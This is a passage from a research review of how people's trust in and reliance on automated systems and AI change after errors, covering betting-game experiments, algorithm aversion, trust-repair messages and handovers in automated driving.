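Ordinary learning can make later failures matter less. The earlier user starts with an estimate of 0.90 worth ten cases, and the first failure lowers it by 8.2 points. Once nine successes have restored her estimate, the next failure lowers it by only 4.3 points, because it now rests on twenty cases. An experimenter would see a first drop nearly twice as large as the second, even though the user treated both failures in the same way.

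By the same logic, a first failure should do more damage if it comes early. Wickens and Xu's surprise account predicts the opposite, because people have had longer to build up expectations before a late failure.

Ebinger and colleagues compared these predictions in their driving simulator. Earlier studies had disagreed. One that used a final questionnaire found that late failures did more harm, while one that added up trust ratings made along the way found that early failures did. Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict to the methods. People can answer a final questionnaire before their trust has recovered from a late failure, while a running total includes more of the slow recovery after an early one. They compared the last rating before a failure with the first rating after it. Trust fell by 30.9% in the 20 drivers whose car first swerved early in a 33 km drive, and by 34.6% in the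 20 whose car first swerved late.

The difference was not significant (p = .63), but that doesn't show that timing is irrelevant. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from about 12 points more damage for early failures to about 19 points more for late ones. All the drivers had completed two earlier drives, one of which included slight swerves. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but the earlier drives may still have affected them.

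In the same experiment, drivers in the early group met a second swerve about 5 km, or a couple of minutes, after the first. Their trust fell after the first swerve, but ten seconds after the second it was significantly higher than at the previous rating. Perhaps the drivers had learned that the car would right itself after about 20 seconds. Trust may also have been recovering so fast that it hid any drop caused by the second swerve. The experiment can't settle this because it had no group that met only one swerve.

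*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* examined external displays that show pedestrians what an automated car is about to do. Average trust started at 4.75, rose to 5.32 after people had used a faultless display, and fell to 4.04 after they had seen malfunctions. The earlier good experience evidently did not keep trust from falling below its starting level. It is unknown whether that experience made the fall larger, because finding out would require a comparison with people who saw malfunctions from the start.

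People may also learn different things from a failure depending on when it happens. In the tractor experiment, participants with farming experience kept checking alarms more than others did, although their trust ratings were no different. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to sturdy machines that seldom err unless something has broken, so they may have read one error as a sign of permanent damage. If so, a first failure matters because it could mean that the system is broken, until later successes show that it isn't. The experiment didn't test this.

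### A design that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could randomly assign people to four groups that differ only in when the system fails. The last column shows how much the failure should lower a user's estimate under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, if the estimate starts at 0.90 and the user starts with ten cases' worth of experience.

| Group | The system fails on | Predicted drop, in points |
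|---|---|---|
| A | Case 20 | 3.2 |
| B | Case 40 | 2.0 |
| C | Case 60 | 1.4 |
| D | Cases 20 and 60 | 1.4 for the failure on case 60 |

If a failure reduces trust because it is surprising after a faultless run, the drop should grow from group A to group C. If a failure counts for less as past cases accumulate, the drop should shrink. Group D tests whether being first matters in itself. Its failure on case 60 comes after as many cases as C's and as long a faultless run as B's, but it is the person's second. If it reduces trust less than either of those failures, neither the number of cases nor the length of the run can explain the difference. Adding more failures to group D would then show whether the loss of trust per failure falls sharply after the first or declines gradually, as it would if people were slowly learning to cope.

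To test whether the first failure matters more than later ones, a study would need participants who saw no errors in training and a measure of checking that was not already near its maximum before the first failure. It would also need many participants, because each person has only one first failure. The comparison by Ebinger and colleagues, with 20 drivers per group, was uncertain by about 15 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 80 drivers per group.

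No experiment since 2020 appears to have run all four groups. Ebinger and colleagues come closest, with a comparison much like A versus C. Yang and colleagues have suitable measurements, since their participants rated their trust after every trial and would have met roughly 4 to 12 failures each, but their published analysis covers how the outcome of a trial changes trust, not whether the order of the failures does. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varied how much people saw of a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were, but it did so to test how well people judge the aid's reliability.

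### How strong the evidence is

Sanchez wrote in 2006 that only limited evidence supported the first-failure effect, citing Molloy and Parasuraman in its favour and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu against it. The evidence for a special loss of trust after the first failure may be weaker still, because Molloy and Parasuraman measured whether people noticed a failure, not what they thought of the system afterwards. Riley (1996), whom Sanchez also cites, found that people used automation no less after each failure than before it.

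There is fairly strong evidence that people handle an unexpected failure badly, because it comes from direct counts of missed failures in more than one task. It is plausible that trust falls further when a failure follows a good run, and the plant experiments support this. The idea that the first failure does extra damage just because it is first has hardly been tested. None of these experiments tested a person's first safe fallback.

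## Which errors lower reliance, and how long the loss lasts

How much trust people lose in a system depends on the number and seriousness of the errors they see, and on how confident the system seemed. Confident errors are a particular problem because they also make the system's confidence scores less believable. Dhuliawala and colleagues used a betting game to test how many confident errors it takes to change people's behavior and how long the change lasts.

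### Confident errors in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers used questions with made-up premises because people in an earlier version had looked up the answers to real ones. Nobody could know the answers, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

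The AI's confidence score was normally a good clue to whether its answer was right. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was 45 to 85% when it was right and 20 to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of them correctly. The 39 people in the control group, who saw only questions like these, judged 92% correctly in the later part of the game, so they had learned to use the scores about as well as anyone could.

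Another 30 people saw ten normal questions, then five in a row on which the AI was wrong with 70 to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. Their average bet was about 5 cents, compared with about 7 cents in the control group, though the gap on the later questions was closer to 1.5 cents than to 2.

People were betting on their own judgement of whether the AI's answer was right. Someone convinced that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against it, so a low bet means that she was unsure how to read the AI. Bets also depend on willingness to take risks. People stood to win or lose the same amount, so anyone who cared only about expected winnings should have bet the full 10 cents whenever she thought she was more likely to be right than wrong, but even the control group bet much less.

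### From one confident error to nine

The researchers also ran the game with one, three, seven and nine confident errors. In the table, "early" means the questions from after the errors through question 40, and "late" means the questions after question 40.

| Confident errors | Step in bets (cents) | Average bet, early / late (cents) | Judgements correct, early / late | Later earnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
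| 0 | – | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 (p = .24) | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% | 188 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% | 147 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% | 118 |

The step in bets comes from an interrupted time-series analysis, which compares people's bets after the errors with their own bets before them. Leaving out some terms that allow for each bet's similarity to the ones just before it, the model is

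bet = β₀ + β₁ × question number + β₂ × (1 after the errors, 0 before)

Here β₁ is any steady drift in bets over the game, and β₂ is the sudden step after the errors that the drift doesn't explain. A β₂ of −1.4 means that bets after the errors were 1.4 cents lower than expected from the earlier bets and the drift. Having many timid gamblers in a group wouldn't produce a step, because they would have bet timidly from the start. The weakness is that the period before the errors covers only ten questions, when people were still learning the game.

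A group of 27 people was too small to show whether one error did no damage or nearly as much as five. The p-value of .24 means that if one error had no effect, chance alone would produce a change at least this large in about a quarter of such experiments. That is too often to rule out chance, but it isn't evidence that one error does nothing. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.3 cents to a rise of about 0.3. The table also doesn't show that people tolerate one error but not three, because the two estimates are only 0.3 cents apart, which is less than the uncertainty in the first one.

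Nine errors lowered bets less than five did, but the people who saw nine errors judged far fewer of the next answers correctly and earned the least money. Nine confident errors in a row may be enough to teach people that high confidence means a wrong answer. They could then have bet large amounts against the AI and lost once its confidence scores became informative again. If this explanation is right, the size of the bets understates the damage, but Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test it.

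After five errors, people were eventually able to tell good answers from bad ones again. They judged 90% of the late answers correctly, almost as many as the control group. But their bets did not recover, so they still earned less.

How long such caution would last outside the game is unknown. The whole game took 6.7 minutes on average, so 45 questions took roughly five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that many people use a system in bursts and that the gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

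The caution also spread to other kinds of question. In a version with 62 people that mixed trivia and maths, the AI made its confident errors on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other. Biswas and colleagues found that about a third of the effect carried over between tasks, though they measured stated beliefs rather than bets.

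### Right answers given with low confidence

Another 40 people saw five correct answers given with only 10 to 40% confidence, the experiment's closest match to an over-cautious system. Their bets also fell below the control group's, but by less than after confident errors.

However, needlessly doubtful answers lowered people's earnings almost as much as confident errors did. After the first 15 questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, people who had seen confident errors earned 4.0, and people who had seen needlessly doubtful answers earned 4.2. Perhaps some people in the last group had learned to ignore low confidence scores, and so accepted doubtful answers that really were wrong. If so, people could learn to override the warnings of a system that hedges too much, even though they don't seem to lose much trust in it.

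Users might not learn the same thing from an unnecessary fallback, because they never see the withheld answer and so can't find out that it was right.

### Serious errors and harmless ones

People care about an error's consequences, but the Beta-Bernoulli rule counts every error the same. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm about something harmless, on the first image, the last image or a random one. Another 117 people had already rated how severe each possible false alarm would be.

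Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. That gap probably understates the effect, because both averages include people who saw no error. Severity mattered most when the error came last, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one. In the military setting, a mild error on the last image left trust about as high as no error did, while a severe one left it 0.85 points lower.

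Reacting more strongly to a severe error can be sensible, because the decision to accept the next output should depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Two systems that each get 13 of 14 images right may need different amounts of checking if one makes mistakes that could kill someone.

Late, severe errors probably lower trust in both military and content-moderation settings, although Freel and colleagues conclude that they do so only in the military one. Moderators' trust was 0.55 points lower after a late, severe error than with no error. This difference was not significant (p = .34) after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the published p-values suggest that the researchers corrected for all 120 possible pairs of the 16 groups. Without the correction, the p-value would be about .003. The setting also had no significant overall effect on trust, and the experiment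 doesn't establish that soldiers are less forgiving than moderators.

In studies like Sanchez's tractor study, which take a single rating at the end, it is impossible to tell whether an error affected the rating because it came late or because it was recent. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors do more harm than late ones. In a student experiment from the Berlin University Alliance, however, trust ratings were lower after a late error than after an early one, although the weight people gave to the AI's advice did not differ significantly. Freel and colleagues did not measure reliance, so it is unclear whether severe errors would change it.

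### When the system improves and trust doesn't

An experiment at Dalhousie University, which used an earlier version of Holland and colleagues' blue-and-orange task, found that a long run of good experiences did not restore trust. Participants' trust fell throughout the 300 trials as the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct, even while it was making no mistakes.

The university's explanation, that people quickly learned to disregard a useless aid and then stopped noticing how it was doing, can't be complete. Holland and colleagues point out that participants' own accuracy rose as the aid improved and fell in another group whose aid got worse. Practice alone can't explain both changes, so people were evidently still using the advice while their opinion of it declined. Use and trust ratings also diverged in Holland and colleagues' own experiment, although trust stayed flat there.

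A better explanation for why trust didn't rise may be that nobody told participants whether the aid was right. They could only compare its advice with their own impression of a difficult image, which they saw for about a second. A participant who would be right 75% of the time on her own would agree with a coin-flipping aid on 50% of the images and with a perfect aid on 75%, so even the perfect aid would seem wrong a quarter of the time. This would make an improvement hard to notice, but it doesn't explain why trust fell.

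Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every trial. Even with this feedback, trust clearly did not follow the aid's reliability as it rose or fell. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was right only half the time. This difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the published statistics appear to treat each person's six blocks of trials as if they came from different people.

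The aid's starting accuracy may matter more. In a second Dalhousie experiment without feedback, 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust did rise as it improved to 100%. This fits the idea that people give up on an aid that starts out worthless. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and it began with lower trust than the group whose aid was right only half the time, so the two groups may have differed from the outset.

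### How quickly trust returns after one error

Most users will encounter a good system that makes an occasional error, rather than one that starts out guessing. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a single error on the third. After every answer, participants rated the answer's reliability and their trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. It took much longer to recover than the reliability ratings did.

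People can show both patterns without holding a grudge. Even someone who judges each answer on its own merits should base her trust in the model on everything it has done so far, including the error. The Beta-Bernoulli rule also predicts that recovery slows. For the earlier user whose estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.82 after a failure, the next success raises it by 1.5 percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only half a point. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do permanent damage, but 17 further questions are too few to show that.

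Each participant also received one of three aids meant to restore trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Because every participant had an aid, the experiment can't show whether any of them worked better than further correct answers alone.

### Apologies, promises and updates

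In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 participants watched a simulated AI identify either shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, so that people could spot mistakes, and others were obscure or invented. The AI was right 80% of the time for ten trials, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Before the last ten, most participants read a message meant to repair trust, in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The rest saw no message.

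The period of poor performance lowered trust by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale, from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Better performance alone then restored only part of the loss. With the update message, trust ended higher than it started and about 0.7 points higher than with no message, although the AI performed identically in both cases. The apology ranked second, roughly 0.3 points above no message in the published comparisons, but it was significantly better only than the denial, which ranked last.

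The update message probably worked best because it gave people a reason to disregard the AI's earlier record. If the model has changed, its old mistakes are weak evidence about its next answer. An apology is not evidence that the model has changed. In this experiment the update message was accurate in the important sense that the AI did improve, from 20% to 80% accuracy. A company could show the same message after an update that fixed nothing, and users might then trust a system that was still wrong most of the time.

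Studies of robots are less encouraging when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly and no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust. There may have been too little time between failures. The stated cause of a failure also seems to matter. In a navigation task by Bai and Chen, explanations that attributed the failure to outside causes repaired trust best. This is a little worrying, because an effective explanation may be false.

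Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The review *AI Apology* (2024) found some support for including an explanation in an apology, but no consensus. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that an explanation after an error should state the system's limits instead of offering a generic acknowledgement. That seems right if the aim is good oversight, because users who know where a system is weak can check those cases and accept the others.

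Much less is known about whether repair changes what people do. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with the AI on every trial, but compared the repair messages by trust ratings. Their agreement data suggest that reliance can recover quickly. The odds that a participant accepted the AI's label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly as when it had just misidentified one. Someone who accepts half the labels after a visible mistake would therefore accept about 62% after a visible success. Some of this difference may reflect the AI's performance over a whole stretch of trials, since most of the visible successes came in its good stretches.

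Two other experiments did measure behavior after an attempt to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had attempted the repair after its failure rather than during the emergency. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, explanations supporting the AI's current answer reduced under-reliance when trust was low, but they did not address its past mistakes.

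## Whether people punish machines more than people for the same error

People who stop relying on an AI system after it fails usually turn to their own judgement or a colleague's, which can also be wrong. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion to mean choosing a human forecaster, often oneself, over an algorithm that performs better. Some instead define it by how people react to errors. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) applies the term to people who trust and use an algorithm less after seeing it err than they would a person who erred. Someone who always prefers her own judgement will avoid a better algorithm even if she forgives its errors as readily as a person's, so she fits the first definition but not the second.

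### Betting on a forecaster

The best-known evidence comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In Study 1, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They saw application details for real former students and predicted each one's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

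The researchers randomly assigned people to make 15 practice forecasts, to watch the model make them, to do both, or to skip the practice. People who practised or watched learned the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They chose once, for all ten. *An example data analysis*, a recount of the Study 1 data, gives the results:

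| Forecasts seen beforehand | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 65% |
| Their own | 90 | 63% |
| The model's | 90 | 26% |
| Both | 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model's forecasts cut the share of participants who bet on it by about 40 percentage points, while seeing their own forecasts hardly changed their choices. Yet betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts.

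The other studies varied the task, the pay and the human alternative. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, but the pay rule varied. People chose the model less often when any forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar, because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. In Studies 3a and 3b, people made ten practice forecasts of how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers, then bet on a single forecast. A perfect answer paid $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. People's errors in this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Study 4 repeated Study 1 with a previous participant as the alternative to the model.

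The last column below compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who did not see the model's. The upper limits for Studies 3a, 3b and 4 follow from the published test statistics.

| Study | Alternative to the model | People | Fall in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 361 | 41 points |
| 2 | Oneself | 206 | No comparison group |
| 3a | Oneself | 410 | At most 13 points |
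| 3b | Oneself | 1,036 | At most 16 points |
| 4 | Another participant | 354 | At most 24 points |

The effect appeared every time, but it was usually smaller than in Study 1. It was smallest in the air-passenger studies, where the model had its greatest advantage.

Dietvorst and colleagues emphasise that even people who saw the model do better tended to avoid it. In Study 1, 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. The published statistics imply that 19 of these 61 (31%) chose it, compared with 2 of the other 29 (7%). So people took the model's relative performance into account, but even those who saw it do better chose it about half as often as people who had never seen it forecast. The corresponding difference was also significant in Studies 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = .11).

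A low opinion of the model doesn't fully explain these choices. In Study 1, 77% of the people who had seen both sets of forecasts bet on themselves. Yet when asked afterwards, this group estimated on average that the model's forecasts would be within five percentiles 37% of the time and their own 32% of the time.

### More than a single mistake

The five studies didn't test how people react to a single machine error. Judging by its earnings, the model in Study 1 came within five percentiles of the actual result only about 18% of the time, so a typical participant watched it miss that target about 12 times in 15. Popular accounts nevertheless often describe algorithm aversion as a reaction to one error. The Decision Lab's *Algorithm Aversion*, for example, claims that many users prefer human judgement "after seeing a single mistake by a machine".

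The studies also had no group that watched a faultless model. They compare people who saw the model's imperfect record with people who saw no record and had only a flattering description, which said "thoughtful analysts" had built the model. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. People who learn that a forecaster is much less accurate than they expected should lower their estimate of it, but that doesn't justify betting on a worse forecaster.

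People in Study 3b also expected far too much of themselves. Those who had seen no forecasts thought they would get 17 states exactly right, but the true figure was about two. People who had watched the model expected about 15 perfect forecasts from it, and people who had practised expected about eight from themselves. Both estimates were roughly half as high as those made without that experience. General confidence ratings do show the asymmetry between model and self. On a 5-point scale, confidence in the model was 0.41 points lower among people who had watched it, while confidence in themselves was 0.14 points lower among people who had practised, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

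### Choosing once and choosing again

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice that they could not change, but most users of an AI system can choose again with every case. Patients who take insulin, for example, can follow an algorithm's recommended dose or set their own each time. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 dosing decisions and found the opposite asymmetry. After the algorithm made a mistake, patients reduced their use of it by less than they increased it after a mistake of their own.

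Suppose a patient follows the algorithm for 60% of her doses. If a mistake by the algorithm lowers that figure by three points and a mistake of her own raises it by five, she follows it for 62% of her doses after one of each. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could rely on an algorithm more even after seeing it make a mistake.

Field data can't easily show that the mistakes caused the changes. A patient who normally follows the algorithm but overrides it once, with a bad result, might have gone back to it anyway. Patients who gave up on the algorithm after a failure may also have contributed few decisions to the data. Lin's laboratory experiment is important because it produced both patterns under controlled conditions. Feedback shifted people towards the human when they chose once, as in the forecasting studies, and towards the algorithm when they chose repeatedly. Lin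 concludes that seeing an algorithm's performance isn't the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may even increase adoption in repeated use.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a single binding choice magnifies small changes of opinion. Someone who slightly prefers her own judgment after the practice round has to use it every time, whereas someone who chooses case by case can try the algorithm again with little risk and keeps seeing her own mistakes.

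Other experiments with repeated decisions also found mild reactions to errors. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller gave 87 people forecasting advice that was good except for occasional lapses. They found no algorithm aversion immediately after bad advice, and people seemed to value the algorithm more over time, though the sample was small. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants also delegated case by case, and they tended to under-react to evidence about the AI, including its errors.

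### Errors that anyone can spot

People also react differently to errors of the same size, depending on how easy the errors are to recognise. Users would notice if a language model wrote that a week has eight days, but most would not notice if it gave the wrong maximum dose for a rare drug, even though that error may be just as large.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call an error blatant when even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. Their paper, *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), reports four experiments. Two compared blatant mistakes with equally large ones that were harder to spot, using a predictive model for numerical estimates and a language model for reasoning problems. In both, people avoided the algorithm more after blatant mistakes. Participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake,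 much as they avoided the algorithm.

This reaction is partly sensible. An adviser who makes a blatant mistake lacks an ability that the user has, so the user might do better alone on similar cases. In another of the experiments, giving participants more expertise weakened the effect. Perhaps the better-informed participants could also see that the algorithm's other answers were good, so they had less need to judge it by its one blatant mistake.

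However, this pattern is bad for oversight, because users lose the most trust over errors they would have caught anyway and less over errors that could get past them. A system that makes only subtle mistakes could therefore keep more trust than it deserves. Müller-Trede and colleagues tested wrong answers rather than fallbacks, but a system that hands back a case the user finds trivial might also look incompetent.

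The fourth experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too. If so, some apparent prejudice against machines may be a reaction to the particular errors researchers showed participants.

### Whether people expect machines to be faultless

A common explanation for algorithm aversion is the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect machines, but not humans, to be faultless. According to this account, people initially trust a machine more than a person, but after an error their trust in the machine falls below their trust in a person who made the same error.

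The schema has two parts, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire about complacency. People with high expectations think machines perform very well. People with all-or-none beliefs think a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Earlier research found only a low correlation between the two, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after an error. This makes sense because someone who expects an aid to be right 98% of the time can see one error without changing her mind, while someone with all-or-none beliefs may conclude that the aid is broken.

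Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested the schema with one visible failure. Across three experiments, 823 people judged ten cases with advice that supposedly came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. Everyone was told that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Half of the participants received ten correct recommendations, while the other half received an obviously wrong seventh recommendation, such as a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

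At the end, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. These averages combine people who saw the failure with people who did not:

| Task | AI | Conventional system | Experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on loans | 76 | 78 | 85 |
| Assessing simulated X-rays | 66 | 70 | 83 |
| Checking chemical containers | 67 | 67 | 79 |

People trusted the colleague most in every task, the opposite of what the schema predicts. The failure lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks, and probably in the loan task, where average trust was 77.7 with the failure and 81.5 without it (p = .053). The drop in trust did not differ significantly between human and machine advisers in any of the three experiments.

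The losses may still have differed. Based on the published figures for the loan task, the difference between the loss for the AI and the loss for the colleague is uncertain by roughly nine points either way, more than twice the average loss. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong advice exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people had been inattentive or too trusting. The results therefore apply only to people who rejected the bad recommendation.

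A later experiment, reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), followed the same people through a simulated X-ray task with an adviser that was supposedly an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. As expected, trust built up, fell during the failures and recovered afterwards, in both people's ratings and their behavior. People rated the expert as most trustworthy, then the AI, then the novice, but they forgave all three about equally.

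The order of those ratings may explain why earlier studies disagreed. People seem to expect more of machines when a study compares an AI with a novice, and less when it compares an AI with an expert. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey note that earlier studies had not presented the human partner as an expert. The two papers are evidence against the perfect automation schema as a description of people in general, although some individuals may hold all-or-none beliefs. Participants in the 2022 experiments also had little reason to expect perfection, because they had been told a figure for the adviser's reliability.

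People might still find machines harder to forgive because they doubt machines can improve. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants rated humans as much better than the model at learning from mistakes. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of health-care research, reports that patients in two studies held a similar view, which made trust in AI harder to repair. This belief is sometimes wrong, since developers can correct a model, but it is reasonable if nobody has told the user about an update.

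### Blame from people who did not make the decision

Many people only hear about a machine's error, or receive a decision that somebody else made with its help. There is good evidence that these people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), 594 people read about a test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who later dropped out or failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were, from 1 to 6.

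When the scenario presented human officers as the usual method, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the human's identical errors scored 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people judged the human more harshly, while their judgment of the algorithm barely changed.

Tariq and colleagues suggest that people are biased against whichever option is unconventional. If they are right, algorithm aversion should weaken as AI becomes ordinary. But the scenario described the conventional option as long established, widely used and essential to the college, all at once, so it's unclear which of these mattered. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a harsh rating of a fictional algorithm is weak evidence about what someone would do with a real one.

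When an AI corrects a human adviser, people seem to blame the adviser and give the AI little credit. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a term's courses in a simulated session with a human adviser. In some sessions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the adviser then noticed the problem unaided, found it by asking an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

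Participants trusted an adviser less after an error and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the error did no lasting harm. They did not trust the AI more for catching it. The loss of trust in the adviser was smallest when the AI stepped in automatically and largest when there was no AI, but these differences were not significant, and each group had only about 26 people. An adviser who expects to lose trust whenever an AI visibly corrects her has some reason to hide its checks, and clients would then know less about how she reached her advice.

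### Against oneself or against another person

Whether people seem to punish machines more depends heavily on the alternative. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the alternative was the participant's own judgement. People have years of experience with their own judgement, so 15 practice forecasts should change their opinion of it less than their opinion of a model that is new to them. They may also like to decide for themselves.

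Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger, avoids this problem. People who had watched only the model were 0.44 points less confident in it than people who had seen nothing, and people who had watched only the stranger were 0.32 points less confident in the stranger. In Study 1, the differences were 0.55 for the model and 0.23 for oneself. The asymmetry is therefore much weaker between two unfamiliar forecasters, but it persisted in people's choices, since seeing the model's forecasts still made them significantly less likely to bet on it.

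Experiments that don't focus on errors also suggest that people are more willing to replace a stranger's judgement with an algorithm's than to replace their own. *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) reports that people generally gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, but this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants who had to delegate a decision chose an algorithm over another person, knowing both were equally accurate.

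There is even evidence that people can be harder on a human than on a machine. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found that, in a simulated building search with remote-controlled vehicles, people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had just made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same one.

The closest evidence on a single visible error comes from the 2022 experiments by Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, which suggest that people lose some trust in any adviser that errs, and no more in machines than in people. But equal losses of trust can affect reliance unequally if people, like Lee and Moray's plant operators, switch to their own judgement once they trust it more than the adviser's. Suppose someone's trust is 66 in an AI and 83 in an expert, close to the averages in the X-ray task, and 62 in herself. If one error lowers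 her trust in either adviser by six points, she starts to overrule the AI but continues to follow the expert. An experimenter who recorded only her decisions would conclude that she had punished the AI more harshly, even though her trust in both fell equally and she simply trusted the AI less to begin with.

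## When an automated vehicle or machine hands control back

When an automated car hands back control, the driver has to take over whether or not she trusts the car, whereas someone who loses trust in a forecasting model can choose to overrule it. The driver decides afterwards whether to switch the automation on again and how closely to watch it.

Those choices depend partly on the kind of automation. A partially automated car, or Level 2, steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road at all times. In a conditionally automated car, or Level 3, the driver can watch a video or play a game but must take over when the car signals. Most takeover experiments simulate Level 3 cars, while most data from real roads come from Level 2 cars.

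### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins when the car detects a limit, such as the end of the motorway or a sensor reading it can't interpret. The driver learns of the takeover only when the car warns her. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a red steering wheel appears on the display, a tone sounds, and a voice announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. The driver then knows how soon she has to take over, but not why.

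While the car waits for the driver to respond, the tone repeats every five seconds, then sounds continuously for the last five seconds. The driver can use this time to look up and work out what the traffic is doing. If she takes control, she learns what the road is like and how well she handles it, but not whether the car could have continued. If she doesn't respond, the car sounds an alarm and stops. Seeing that an ignored request ends in a stop may reassure her about the car, but it may also make the next request seem less urgent.

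Most drivers take back control in far less than thirty seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. An analysis of 520 cases from the research literature found an overall average of 2.72 seconds, though averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A short time shows only that the driver acted quickly, and she may have her hands on the wheel before she understands why she needs to take over.

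### Trust after a takeover request and after a malfunction

Ebinger and colleagues cite two simulator experiments at Ulm University as earlier evidence on how trust recovers. Both tracked drivers' trust through handovers. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car overtook other traffic by itself. The researchers repeatedly paused the simulation and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about trusting the car.

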